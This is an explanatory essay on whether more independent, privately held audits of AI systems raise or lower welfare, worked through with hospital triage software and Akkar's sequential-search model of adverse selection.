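# Do more independent auditors of an AI system raise or lower welfare when buyers hold their findings privately?

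## What does an audit tell a buyer, and what would it mean for welfare to rise?

An audit of an AI system is an examination by a body that neither built nor sells it. Organisations commission audits because a buyer usually cannot tell how good a system is until she has paid for it and used it. Economists have studied trade in goods whose quality is hidden from buyers since about 1970, and one strand of that work implies that more testing can leave buyers as a group worse off when each keeps her results private.

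Suppose a hospital is considering buying a triage system for its emergency department. The software reads a patient's vital signs, history and nursing notes and estimates how urgently the patient needs care. Such purchases are common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that 88% of those hospitals had tools from third-party developers.

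A hospital cannot learn from a brochure how well the system will do on its own patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and found an average AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher risk score to a patient who goes on to deteriorate than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Results vary widely. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, covered 14 studies with AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991 and found no prospective or randomised trial among them. A system can also do well where its developer tested it and badly elsewhere. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic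 health records, had an AUC of 0.63 when outsiders tested it, far below the advertised figure.

So the hospital commissions an audit, in which an outside body runs the system on a sample of the hospital's own past patients and reports back. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gives similar advice. According to the law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals should ask vendors for validation evidence and, where possible, for help testing the system on a sample that resembles the setting where it will be used. In late 2023 the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, proposed a nationwide network of laboratories to test health AI, but the plan was scrapped, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. A hospital that arranges its own audit normally keeps the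 findings to itself.

Suppose the audit is unfavorable and the hospital declines to buy the system. The vendor can then go to another hospital, which has its own auditor and has never seen the first report. Does having more independent auditors raise or lower welfare when each reports only to its own buyer?

### The purchase as a model

Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, models the question with a vendor who approaches a number of buyers one at a time, in random order, until one accepts. Before costs, deploying a good system is worth 1 to the buyer and deploying a bad one is worth 0. The prior, ρ, is the chance that the system is good, as everyone judges it before any audit. The deployment cost, c, includes money, staff time and disruption. The expected value of deploying, before costs, equals the chance that the system is good, so a buyer should deploy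 only if that chance exceeds c.

In Akkar's version, the vendor holds a single asset, and c is the lowest price he will accept for it. Treating c as a deployment cost doesn't change the arithmetic, but a vendor can sell the same software many times, and that difference needs separate examination. Two grades of quality are also a crude description of a triage system that may rank adults well and children poorly. This simplification does limited harm here because the hospital's decision is also yes or no.

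An audit signal is whatever the audit lets the buyer infer about quality, in the simplest case a pass or a fail. In the standard example, half of systems are good, and each audit passes 80% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. The deployment cost, c, is either 0.25 (the low-cost case) or 0.6 (the high-cost case). The pass rates come from Akkar, who sets c at 0.2. At that cost, a buyer holding a failed audit is exactly indifferent between buying and refusing, so the example uses 0.25 to avoid the tie.

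The standard example assumes that an auditor passes 80% of the systems that are worth deploying and 20% of those that are not. These pass rates differ from the percentages in a validation study, which measure how well one system performs on patients. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, for example, gives a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 86.1% for one version of a triage product, meaning that the software flagged 84.5% of abnormal X-rays and cleared 86.1% of normal ones. An auditor would look at figures like these before deciding whether to pass the system.

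### From a pass to a probability

The weight of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that finding for a good system divided by its probability for a bad one. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a fail has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds that a system is good are the chance that it is good divided by the chance that it is bad, and the rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. Half of systems are good, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. A pass makes them 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the system is good. A fail makes them 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Counting gives the same answer for a pass. Among 100 systems, 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones pass, so 40 of the 50 that pass are good.

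The 80% pass rate matches the 80% belief only because the starting odds were even. If only one system in five had been good, the starting odds would have been 1 to 4, and a pass from the same auditor would have raised the chance that the system was good to just 50%. That is enough to justify buying in the low-cost case but not in the high-cost case. The same report can therefore support a purchase in one market and not in another, which matters a lot if other hospitals have already refused the systems that reach a hospital.

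### Total surplus

The measure of welfare is total surplus: the expected gains from deploying good systems minus the expected losses from deploying bad ones. A good system deployed adds 1 − c, and a bad one destroys c, so

$$\text{total surplus} = \rho\,(1-c)\,P(\text{deployed} \mid \text{good}) \;-\; (1-\rho)\,c\,P(\text{deployed} \mid \text{bad}).$$

Welfare excludes the price because a payment only moves money between buyer and vendor. It also excludes audit fees, so all audits here are treated as free. Harm to patients counts only to the extent that the values 1 and 0 already include it.

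With one buyer and one audit, the buyer deploys after a pass and refuses after a fail, in both cost cases. The surplus is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.275 in the low-cost case and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.100 in the high-cost case. For comparison, a buyer with no audit acts on the prior alone, and so always deploys at a cost of 0.25 and never deploys at 0.6. A buyer with perfect information deploys every good system and no bad one.

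| | Low-cost case (c = 0.25) | High-cost case (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.250 | 0 |
| One audit | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Perfect information | 0.375 | 0.200 |

Without an audit, the high-cost buyer in one column would refuse the system and the low-cost buyer in the other would buy it, so the audit changes the first buyer's decision only if the system passes and the second's only if it fails. The low-cost buyer gains little from this. Out of 100 systems, the audit stops her from buying 40 bad ones but also 10 good ones, and at her cost she loses 0.75 on each good system she forgoes, three times what she saves on each bad one. If a good deployment is worth $10 million, the low-cost hospital should pay no more than $250,000 for its audit, while the high-cost hospital could pay up to $1 million.

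Because of the same trade-off, the number of bad systems caught is a poor measure of welfare. An audit regime can catch more bad systems and still lower total surplus if it also makes buyers reject enough good ones. Buyers may also deploy more good systems under a regime, but losses from the bad ones they deploy can cancel the gain.

### Why a lone buyer cannot lose from a better audit

If the hospital were the only buyer, a better free audit could never hurt it, because the hospital could always ignore the improvement.

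The statistician David Blackwell made this precise in 1951 and 1953. One audit is less informative than another if someone could produce its findings by adding noise to the other's. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, this holds exactly when every decision-maker who reasons by Bayes' rule finds the better audit at least as useful, whatever her prior and whatever is at stake. Consider an audit that passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. A buyer who reversed its finding at random one time in eight would get pass rates of 80% and 20%, the same as the standard audit. She can therefore do anything with the sharper audit that she could do with the standard one, and using its findings unaltered raises her surplus to 0.325 in the low-cost case and 0.150 in the high-cost case.

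"At least as well" can mean no gain at all. If an audit passes 55% of good systems and 45% of bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a system is good from 50% to 55%, and a fail lowers it to 45%. Neither change crosses 0.25 or 0.6, so neither buyer would act differently, and the audit is worth nothing to them.

Blackwell's criterion also cannot rank every pair of audits. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that it is only a partial order, because it ranks one audit above another only if the first is more useful in all decision problems. Suppose a strict auditor passes half of good systems and no bad ones, while a lenient auditor passes every good system and half of the bad ones. A pass from the strict auditor is a conclusive pass, meaning that a bad system could never obtain it, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. Which audit is better depends on the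 cost of deployment. In the high-cost case, the strict audit yields 0.100 and the lenient one 0.050. In the low-cost case, the lenient audit yields 0.3125 and the strict one 0.250. The strict audit is then no better than having no audit, because even a failed system has a one-in-three chance of being good and the buyer takes it anyway.

Blackwell's guarantee requires the buyer to choose her best action afresh after each finding, a condition that real procurement can easily break. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that under other decision rules more informative data can do harm. For example, a hospital that buys whatever passes would lose 0.025 on average with the weak 55/45 audit in the high-cost case. With no audit, it would have refused to buy and lost nothing.

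The theorem also has a less obvious limit, which is where the problem with private audits starts. It compares audits for a buyer whose prior is fixed. In a market with other audited buyers, a change in their audits changes which systems are still unsold when the vendor reaches her, and so changes the prior she should have.

### The winner's curse and adverse selection

One name economists give to this sort of bad news is the winner's curse, the tendency of whoever wins an object to have overestimated its value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) illustrates it with dealers bidding for a raw diamond. The stone will resell for about the same amount whoever cuts it, but each dealer estimates that amount differently, and the highest bid tends to come from the most optimistic dealer. Because winning is a sign of having overestimated, sensible dealers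 bid less than they think the stone is worth.

In its original setting, adverse selection concerns which goods are offered for sale. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars. An owner knows whether her car is good but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of good cars prefer to keep them. In Akerlof's worked case, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values any car at one and a half times its worth to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, who will not pay p for it. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

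When audits are private, adverse selection means that the systems offered to a buyer get worse because other informed buyers, each acting sensibly on her own report, have already refused some of them. Akerlof's result depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer, but in Akkar's main analysis it makes no difference whether the vendor knows the quality of his own product.

### Three meanings of "more auditing"

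More auditing can mean more buyers, each with its own auditor. If a vendor can approach ten hospitals instead of two, the market can generate ten reports, though no hospital reads more than one. More auditing can also mean more auditors per buyer, as when the same number of hospitals each get a second opinion before deciding. Or it can mean more accurate findings from the same auditors, so that good systems pass more often, bad ones pass less often, or both.

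The distinction between these kinds of increase matters little when there is only one buyer. No other buyers enter, and neither a second report nor a sharper first one can hurt her, because both improve her information in Blackwell's sense. With several buyers, the effect on welfare depends on the kind of increase. New buyers add to the number of refusals that may lie behind an offer, whereas a second report or a sharper test changes how strongly each refusal suggests that the system is bad.

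## Why is a refusal elsewhere bad news for the next buyer?

When a vendor moves on after a refusal, the next hospital knows only that the vendor is still looking for a buyer. A vendor is more likely to still be looking if its system is bad, because auditors fail bad systems more often than good ones. The strength of this inference depends on how many hospitals the vendor could already have visited and how readily they refuse.

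### How the vendor finds a buyer

In Akkar's model, the vendor can visit up to n buyers, and every order of visits is equally likely. Each buyer he reaches either pays the vendor's lowest acceptable price, c, or refuses. If all n refuse, nobody deploys the system. Visits cost the vendor nothing, so he never gives up early. The audits are independent in that, among systems of the same quality (good or bad), one auditor's finding doesn't help predict another's.

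Every buyer knows n, the prior and the auditors' pass rates, but none knows her place in the queue, and the vendor has little reason to tell her. Cavounidis (2022), in *Chunky Information and Adverse Selection*, points out that a seller's history in such a queue can contain only refusals, so a seller who has one keeps quiet about it. In the housing market, Akkar notes, the estate agency RE/MAX advises owners to relist a property that has gone stale so that it looks new. A vendor on his first visit would like to say so, but every other vendor would make the same claim.

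A fixed price looks artificial, since a keen buyer could offer more, so Akkar also studies a version in which each buyer names a take-it-or-leave-it price. That version always has an equilibrium in which nobody offers more than c, because a vendor who expects no better offer later will accept c now, and a higher bid would waste money. These equilibria can produce any level of total surplus that buyers can reach in equilibrium with free bidding. Assuming a fixed price therefore makes little difference to conclusions about welfare.

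### What an offer implies

Let r_H be the chance that a buyer refuses a good system and r_L the chance that she refuses a bad one (H and L stand for high and low quality). Suppose k buyers are ahead of her in the queue. The vendor reaches her only if all k refuse, which happens with probability r_H^k if the system is good. She is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to n − 1 buyers ahead of her. The chance that a good system ever reaches her is therefore the average of these powers, (1 + r_H + … + r_H^(n−1))/n. The same expression with r_L gives the chance for a bad system. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two chances, and the n cancels:

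$$\text{odds after an offer} \;=\; \text{prior odds}\times\frac{S(r_H)}{S(r_L)}, \qquad \text{where } S(r)=1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{\,n-1}$$

The left side gives a buyer's odds that the system is good after the vendor has approached her but before she has read her audit. Sensible buyers refuse bad systems at least as often as good ones, so the fraction on the right is never above 1, and an offer never raises those odds.

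In the standard example with just two hospitals, Eastside and Westside, each buys after a pass and refuses after a fail. Then r_H is 0.2 and r_L is 0.8, so the fraction is 1.2/1.8, or two-thirds. The odds fall from 1:1 to 2:3, and the belief from 50% to 40%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, half of each kind go to Eastside first and half go to Westside. Westside refuses 10 of its 50 good systems and 40 of its 50 bad ones, and the refused systems then go to Eastside. Eastside therefore sees 150 systems, of which 60 are good. Half of the systems that came to it first are good, but only one in five of those that Westside refused are. Eastside can't tell whether Westside has already refused a system, so it has to treat each one as having a 40% chance of being good.

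Eastside then updates this lower starting belief using the audit result. A pass raises it to 73%, compared with 80% for a lone buyer, and a fail lowers it to 14%, compared with 20%. The 73% is also the share of good systems among those the two hospitals deploy (96 good and 36 bad).

The formula depends mainly on the gap between r_H and r_L, and much less on the number of refusals. Suppose half of all hospitals refuse because they have no budget, whatever their auditors find. Refusals become more common, with r_H at 0.6 and r_L at 0.9, but each one carries less information. The fraction is then 1.6/1.9, and an offer lowers the belief only to about 46%. Refusals from a dozen hospitals with no money do little damage to a vendor's reputation, provided the next buyer knows that lack of money is the usual reason for refusing.

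### When beliefs and decisions fit together

A buyer's belief depends on how often other buyers refuse, and those buyers decide whether to refuse by forming beliefs in the same way. A rule and a belief form an equilibrium if the formula yields the belief when all buyers follow the rule, and a buyer who holds the belief can do no better than follow the rule. Akkar looks at equilibria in which every buyer uses the same rule, and proves that at least one always exists.

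With two hospitals, buying after a pass and refusing after a fail is an equilibrium in both cases of the standard example, because the deployment costs of 0.25 and 0.6 both lie between 14% and 73%. It is also the only equilibrium in each case.

If the cost rises to 0.75, this rule no longer holds. If both hospitals buy after every pass, a system with a pass has only a 73% chance of being good, so neither should buy. But if neither ever buys, a refusal carries no information, so the belief that the system is good stays at 50% until a pass raises it to 80%, and both should buy. In equilibrium, each hospital buys after about 77% of passes. At that rate, a passed system has exactly a 75% chance of being good, so both hospitals are indifferent between buying and refusing.

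Sometimes buyers could settle on more than one rule. Akkar's example has two hospitals, the usual pass rates and a cost of 0.2. If Westside buys every system it sees, a vendor who turns up at Eastside cannot have been to Westside first, so the vendor's approach is no longer bad news. A failed system then has a 20% chance of being good, just enough for Eastside to buy it, so both hospitals can keep buying everything. If Westside instead refuses failed systems, a failed system at Eastside has only a 14% chance of being good, and Eastside should refuse it too.

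| Two hospitals, c = 0.2 | Both buy regardless | Both refuse after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Belief when approached | 50% | 40% |
| Belief after a fail | 20% | 14% |
| Good systems deployed | 100% | 96% |
| Bad systems deployed | 100% | 36% |
| Total surplus | 0.300 | 0.348 |

Both rules are equilibria at any cost between about 0.143 and 0.2, and neither leaves a buyer indifferent, so the exact tie at 0.2 isn't essential. At a cost of 0.17, total surplus is 0.368 if both hospitals refuse after a fail and 0.330 if both buy regardless. In a third equilibrium, hospitals refuse about 40% of failed systems and surplus is 0.336.

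### Why the more selective equilibrium has the higher surplus

Akkar calls one buying rule more selective than another if, whatever the audit finds, a buyer is no more likely to buy under the first rule than under the second. He proves that any two equilibria of a market can be ranked by selectivity, and that total surplus is at least as high in the more selective one.

In the example with c = 0.2, the two rules lead to different outcomes only for systems that fail both audits. Out of 100 systems, 2 good ones and 32 bad ones fail both. Deploying all 34 gains 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and loses 32 × 0.2 = 6.4. The net loss is 4.8 per 100 systems, or 0.048 per system, which is the difference between 0.348 and 0.300.

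The general argument has the same shape. A buyer who refuses in the more selective equilibrium only suspects that others have refused before her. The systems whose fate is at stake are those that every buyer refuses, so the truth about them is worse than she feared. In symbols, with S as defined above,

$$\left(\frac{r_H}{r_L}\right)^{n-1} \;\le\; \frac{S(r_H)}{S(r_L)}.$$

The left side gives the change in the odds when a buyer knows that all n − 1 others have refused, and the right side gives the change when she knows only that the vendor has approached her. If buyers loosen their rule very slightly, they occasionally accept the best finding they used to refuse. When this changes the outcome, it is almost always because one buyer now accepts while the other n − 1 still refuse, so the left side gives the true odds. She was already right to refuse at the higher odds on the right, so the extra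 sales lose money on average. A large loosening is a series of small ones, and Akkar shows that once one step lowers surplus, further steps cannot raise it again.

A stricter rule is not always better, since never buying is the strictest rule and yields nothing. The result compares equilibria of the same market but doesn't show which one buyers will reach. At a cost of 0.17, two hospitals that buy everything would both gain if both began to refuse failed systems, but neither would gain by doing so alone. While Westside buys everything, a failed system at Eastside has a 20% chance of being good, which makes it worth buying.

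The amount of adverse selection in a market is therefore a poor guide to its welfare. When both hospitals buy everything, an offer is not bad news, yet total surplus is lower.

### What a buyer leaves out of account

Even when there is only one equilibrium, buyers as a group may not be doing as well as they could. In the high-cost case, where c is 0.6 and two hospitals buy after a pass, total surplus is 0.084, or 0.042 for each hospital. If Westside announced that it would never buy, it would give up its 0.042. Eastside would then see every system without Westside having screened it first, and its expected gain would rise to 0.100, the figure for a lone buyer. The hospitals' total surplus would therefore rise by 0.016.

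Westside has no reason to do this. Its purchases leave Eastside worse off by 0.058, partly because Westside takes good systems that Eastside would have bought and partly because the systems left for Eastside are mostly bad. Westside bears none of this loss, which economists call an externality. Compensation could in principle solve the problem, but one hospital seems unlikely to pay another to stop buying software.

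Hospitals lose money on average when they buy systems that another hospital has refused. If Westside has refused a system and Eastside's auditor passes it, the two findings cancel out, and the system has a 50% chance of being good. At a cost of 0.6, Eastside should not buy it. But Eastside doesn't know about the refusal. Allowing for the possibility of one, it puts the chance that the system is good at 73% and buys. This is the right decision for Eastside on average, because its profits on systems that came to it first outweigh its losses on those Westside had refused.

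Akkar contrasts his buyers with the voters in a 2020 model by Chen, Ekmekci and Lauermann, where an organiser approaches voters one by one in search of a veto. Those voters share a goal, so each chooses what would be best if hers were the last chance to veto. A buyer in Akkar's market cares only whether she herself gets a good system, so she responds to the expected number of earlier refusals. A regulator maximising total surplus would prefer that she assume everybody else had refused, and buy only if buying still made sense.

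### Earlier models of the same problem

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) is an early model of this problem in bank lending. Lenders run independent, imperfect tests on loan applicants and compete by announcing interest rates. An applicant needs to pass only one bank's test to get a loan, so with more banks, more applicants pass at least one, and the average borrower becomes less creditworthy. The pass rates in the standard example give the same decline, from 80% good borrowers with one bank to 73% with two.

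Price competition has an effect that is absent from Akkar's market. Broecker shows that if all banks charge the same rate, any one of them can improve its mix of borrowers by charging slightly less. Applicants go to the cheaper bank first, so its rivals are left with more of those it has refused. Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues note in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening* that, when screening is free, this means no equilibrium exists in which banks set a rate and stick to it. They find that one does exist when the cost of screening rises fast enough as banks do more of it.

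The model closest to Akkar's comes from finance. In Zhu's *Finding a Good Price in Opaque Over-the-Counter Markets* (2012), a seller visits dealers one at a time to sell an asset, and no dealer can see what happened at the others. A visit therefore suggests that other dealers have quoted poor prices. The formula for a dealer's belief is the same as Akkar's, and with two dealers whose signals are right 80% of the time, it gives the same 73% after a good signal. But in Zhu's market every sale is worthwhile, because the distressed seller values the asset less than any dealer does, whatever its quality. Harm therefore comes only from missed sales, while in Akkar's market it can also come from sales that should not have happened.

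Zhu gives a numerical example in a 2010 draft. A good asset is worth 1 to dealers and a bad one 0.5, half of assets are good, and the seller values the asset at 80% of what dealers would. If dealers' signals are right 70% of the time, owners of good assets can no longer sell at an acceptable price once there are more than two dealers. With signals that are right 90% of the time, the limit is ten. As the number of dealers grows, the possibility that others have already refused the asset comes to cancel a good signal completely. A dealer's estimate then falls back towards the average of 0.75, below the 0.8 that the owner of a good asset requires. A seller can avoid this by committing to visit a small favoured group first. Dealers in that group can then bid again, but those outside it become even more pessimistic about any asset that reaches them.

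Zhu's seller and Akkar's vendor search in the same way whether their goods are good or bad. In *Search With Adverse Selection*, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2016) instead assume that the searcher is better informed than the people being visited, and that each visit has a cost. Their 2011 draft describes a homeowner who knows whether a repair is cheap or expensive to do, while the tradesmen can only guess. A homeowner with an expensive job gains more from trying one tradesman after another until one underestimates the cost. A call is therefore evidence that the job is expensive, and prices can stay far from true costs even when a visit costs almost nothing. Kim and Pease (2017), in *Costly search with adverse selection*, call this inference the solicitation curse. In their market too, it arises because low-quality sellers search harder, rather than because earlier buyers refused. Both reasons could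 easily apply together in a market where vendors know what they are selling.

Lauermann and Wolinsky also came close to Akkar's point about better information. In their 2011 draft, total surplus does not rise steadily as tradesmen's signals improve. The job always gets done in their model, so search is the only source of waste. Homeowners have little reason to shop around when signals are very poor, and when signals are very good, a homeowner with an expensive job has little hope of finding a tradesman who will mistake it for a cheap one. Waste is greatest between these extremes, because the signals are accurate enough to make such a mistake valuable to the homeowner but still poor enough to make it likely.

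None of these models lets buyers choose how much information to acquire. In Cavounidis's model, appraisers, who might be venture capitalists looking at a start-up, meet a prospect in random order, and each decides on the spot how much testing to pay for. The answer depends on whether information comes in arbitrarily small amounts. If it does, an appraiser stops testing and refuses as soon as her belief falls to the point where more testing would not pay. A prospect that she refuses is therefore only just not worth testing. A newcomer might be seeing either that prospect or a fresh one, so testing is worth her while on average, and any number of appraisers can make a profit.

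Cavounidis calls information chunky when every test costs at least some minimum amount. A bad result then pushes the belief well past that point, so refused prospects are distinctly bad. Each active appraiser makes the next one more pessimistic, until newcomers neither test nor buy. In one of his illustrations, five active appraisers are enough to keep out a sixth. Crowding plays no part in this, since an appraiser pays only if a prospect reaches her. An audit of a triage system on a hospital's own records looks more like the chunky kind, because somebody has to extract the data and install the software before getting the first result.

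## Does welfare rise or fall as more separately audited buyers enter?

Each new hospital gives a vendor one more chance to sell. That raises the share of good systems that somebody deploys, and it raises the share of bad ones too. A system goes undeployed only if all n hospitals refuse it, which happens with probability r_H^n if it is good and r_L^n if it is bad. Total surplus is therefore

$$\text{total surplus} = (1-c)\,\rho\,\bigl(1-r_H^{\,n}\bigr)\;-\;c\,(1-\rho)\,\bigl(1-r_L^{\,n}\bigr).$$

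In the standard example, hospitals that buy after a pass and refuse after a fail have r_H = 0.2 and r_L = 0.8. With three hospitals in the low-cost case, the formula gives 0.375 × 0.992 − 0.125 × 0.488 = 0.311.

| Hospitals | Good systems deployed | Bad systems deployed | Good share of deployed systems | Surplus, low-cost case | Surplus, high-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.275 | 0.100 |
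| 2 | 96.0% | 36.0% | 72.7% | 0.315 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% | 0.311 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 59.0% | 62.8% | 0.301 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 67.2% | 59.8% | 0.291 | 0 |

In the low-cost case, adding a second hospital raises surplus, but each one after that lowers it. Surplus is 0.276 with seven hospitals and 0.271 with eight, which is less than with a single hospital. With twenty it is 0.251, just above the 0.25 buyers would get with no audits. In the high-cost case, even the second hospital lowers surplus, and with five none is left.

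### What the newest hospital adds

The order in which the vendor visits hospitals doesn't affect whether any of them eventually deploys a system, so we can assume the vendor visits the newest hospital last. Adding that hospital then changes the outcome only for systems that every other hospital has refused and that its own auditor passes.

Suppose there are 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, and the first hospital refuses 20 of the good and 80 of the bad. The second hospital's auditor passes 80% of those 20 and 20% of those 80, so the hospital buys 16 of each. At a cost of 0.25, the good systems produce a gain of 12 and the bad ones a loss of 4. At a cost of 0.6, the gain is 6.4 and the loss is 9.6. A third hospital chooses from the remaining 4 good systems and 64 bad ones and buys about 3 good and 13 bad, which produces a small net loss even at the lower cost.

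In odds, and as long as the hospitals keep to the same buying rule, the nth hospital raises total surplus only if

$$\text{prior odds}\times\left(\frac{r_H}{r_L}\right)^{n-1}\times\text{likelihood ratio of a pass}\;>\;\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The left side compares the evidence from one pass with the evidence from n − 1 refusals. In the standard example it is 4 for the first hospital, 1 for the second, 1/4 for the third and 1/16 for the fourth. The right side is 1/3 in the low-cost case, which the left side exceeds only for the first two hospitals, so surplus peaks at two. In the high-cost case the right side is 3/2, which the left side exceeds only for the first hospital, so surplus peaks at one.

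At a lower cost, a third hospital can also raise total surplus. If c is 0.17, a lone hospital buys every system, and total surplus is 0.330. It rises to 0.368 with two hospitals and 0.370 with three, when each refuses systems that fail its audit. A fourth hospital lowers it to 0.364. Part of the benefit of entry here comes from adverse selection, because a hospital that suspects another has already refused a system has a reason to act on a failed audit it would otherwise ignore.

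More accurate audits make the decline much slower, but it still begins with the second hospital. If an audit passes 95% of good systems and 5% of bad ones, a pass and a fail still cancel exactly, so a second hospital still lowers surplus whenever c is above one half. In the high-cost case, the second hospital lowers surplus only from 0.175 to 0.170, and surplus reaches zero with 22 hospitals.

### When a pass is no longer enough

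As in the two-hospital market, the probability a hospital should assign to a system being good after it passes the audit equals the share of good systems among those deployed. With four hospitals, this is 62.8%, just enough to justify a cost of 0.6. With five, it would be 59.8%, which is too low.

Hospitals then buy after only some passes, as two hospitals do at a cost of 0.75. Here they buy after about 98.6% of passes. At that rate, a passed system has exactly a 60% chance of being good, and each hospital expects to gain nothing from buying it. The vendor receives only his lowest acceptable price, so total surplus equals the hospitals' gains, which are zero.

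Adding more hospitals changes little from here. Each hospital buys after a smaller share of passes, while the chance that at least one buys levels off at about 98.6% for a good system and 65.7% for a bad one. Deployment is still evidence of quality, since a deployed system is good 60% of the time and one that every hospital has refused is good only about 4% of the time. But the gains from the good systems exactly offset the losses from the bad ones.

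Akkar uses the same example and reports that surplus is zero with more than three buyers, but the formula gives 0.023 with four and zero with five or more. His threshold and his limiting deployment rates of 95% and 63% match the formula for an audit with pass rates of 75% and 25%. His figures were therefore probably drawn for a slightly weaker audit than the one he describes, but the pattern is the same.

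### Akkar's theorem on large markets

Akkar shows that surplus in equilibrium always lies between the full-information level, ρ(1 − c), and the no-information level, which is the larger of ρ − c and 0. Surplus cannot be negative because a buyer can always refuse. It cannot fall below ρ − c because she can also ignore her audit and buy. If surplus were below ρ − c, the systems that every buyer refuses would be worth buying on average. A buyer would then do better to buy any system she was offered, so the market would not be in equilibrium.

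So private audits can't leave these buyers worse off than no audits would, at least while audits are free. But extra buyers can eliminate all the value the audits created.

In his Theorem 1, the level that surplus approaches as the number of buyers grows depends only on whether the audit can produce a conclusive pass, a finding that a bad system could never obtain. If it can, surplus eventually rises with each new buyer and approaches the full-information level. If it can't, surplus eventually falls and approaches the no-information level, or reaches it, as in the high-cost case. An audit that passes 99% of good systems and 1% of bad ones has the same limit as one that passes 55% of good systems and 45% of bad ones, but surplus gets close to it only with many more buyers.

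The proof starts with the case where an audit can return a conclusive pass, which only a good system can get. Suppose hospitals buy only after a conclusive pass. They then refuse every bad system, so a bad system visits all n hospitals, while a good one makes at most 1/(1 − r_H) visits on average, however large n is. Being offered a system therefore multiplies the odds that it is good by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Past some number of hospitals, no weaker good finding can offset this, so hospitals do buy only after a conclusive pass, as supposed. From then on, nobody deploys a bad system, and each new hospital gives a good system one more chance to get a conclusive pass.

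Adverse selection helps in this half of the theorem because it makes hospitals so suspicious that they stop acting on evidence that could mislead them. The one finding they still trust is credible however suspicious they become.

Suppose the best possible finding has a finite likelihood ratio and hospitals buy only after receiving it. If good and bad systems get this finding with probabilities 1 − r_H and 1 − r_L, then in a very large market they make about 1/(1 − r_H) and 1/(1 − r_L) visits, respectively. An offer therefore multiplies the odds that the system is good by (1 − r_L)/(1 − r_H), and the best finding multiplies them by the inverse. The two effects cancel, so a hospital with the best finding is back at the prior. Zhu found the same cancellation among his dealers.

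If the average system is worth deploying (ρ exceeds c), the hospital buys. Every system then has some fixed chance of success at each visit and an almost unlimited number of visits, so nearly all are eventually deployed. Surplus approaches ρ − c from above because the good systems are nearly all deployed first. In the standard example, only 0.8% of good systems remain undeployed after three hospitals, against 51.2% of bad ones, so nearly all the systems that later hospitals deploy are bad. If ρ is below c, a hospital whose belief equals the prior won't buy. The hospital ends up indifferent about buying, as with five hospitals in the high-cost case, or never buys if the audit reveals nothing.

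### An audit with a conclusive pass

Akkar illustrates the favourable half of the theorem with an audit that 75% of good systems and no bad systems pass. A system that fails has a 20% chance of being good, as in the standard example. When hospitals buy only after a pass, the second term of the formula disappears and surplus is ρ(1 − c)(1 − 0.25^n).

In the low-cost case with one hospital, the conclusive audit yields 0.281, barely more than the standard audit's 0.275. With five hospitals, it yields 0.375 and the standard audit 0.291. In the high-cost case, the conclusive audit yields 0.150 with one hospital and almost 0.200 with five, while the standard audit yields nothing. So when the cost is low, the choice of audit matters little to a lone buyer but a great deal in a market with many buyers. The conclusive audit is assumed to rule out a bad system with certainty, which may not be possible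 for AI systems.

Even when a pass is conclusive, adding hospitals may not raise surplus, because the theorem concerns the most selective equilibrium and Akkar shows that a worse one can exist alongside it. When he sets c at 0.2, hospitals that all buy everything have no reason to stop, just as with the standard audit, and surplus stays at 0.300 however many hospitals there are. In the selective equilibrium, surplus is 0.375 with two hospitals and approaches 0.400 as more enter.

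Buying everything is an equilibrium at any cost up to 0.2 but not at 0.25 or 0.6, so this problem does not arise in either running case. The risk is greatest when deployment costs little, because buyers then lose little by skipping the report and may all get used to skipping it.

A second qualification comes from Lauermann and Wolinsky, whose searchers pay for each visit and know their own type. Akkar's audit has a fixed list of possible findings, so a conclusive pass, if there is one, has a definite probability. In Lauermann and Wolinsky's 2011 draft, findings vary continuously and can be arbitrarily strong, but none is conclusive. They show that prices then reveal the truth only if very strong findings are common enough. If these findings are too rare, searchers with expensive jobs search for so long that good and bad types can end up trading at the same price, even when a visit costs almost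 nothing. Their market differs from Akkar's in several ways, but their result suggests caution about reading his condition as "some findings are extremely persuasive".

### How long "eventually" can take

The theorem describes the limit as the number of buyers grows, and a market with a handful of buyers may be far from that limit. Surplus can move away from its limiting value as many more buyers enter before it starts to converge.

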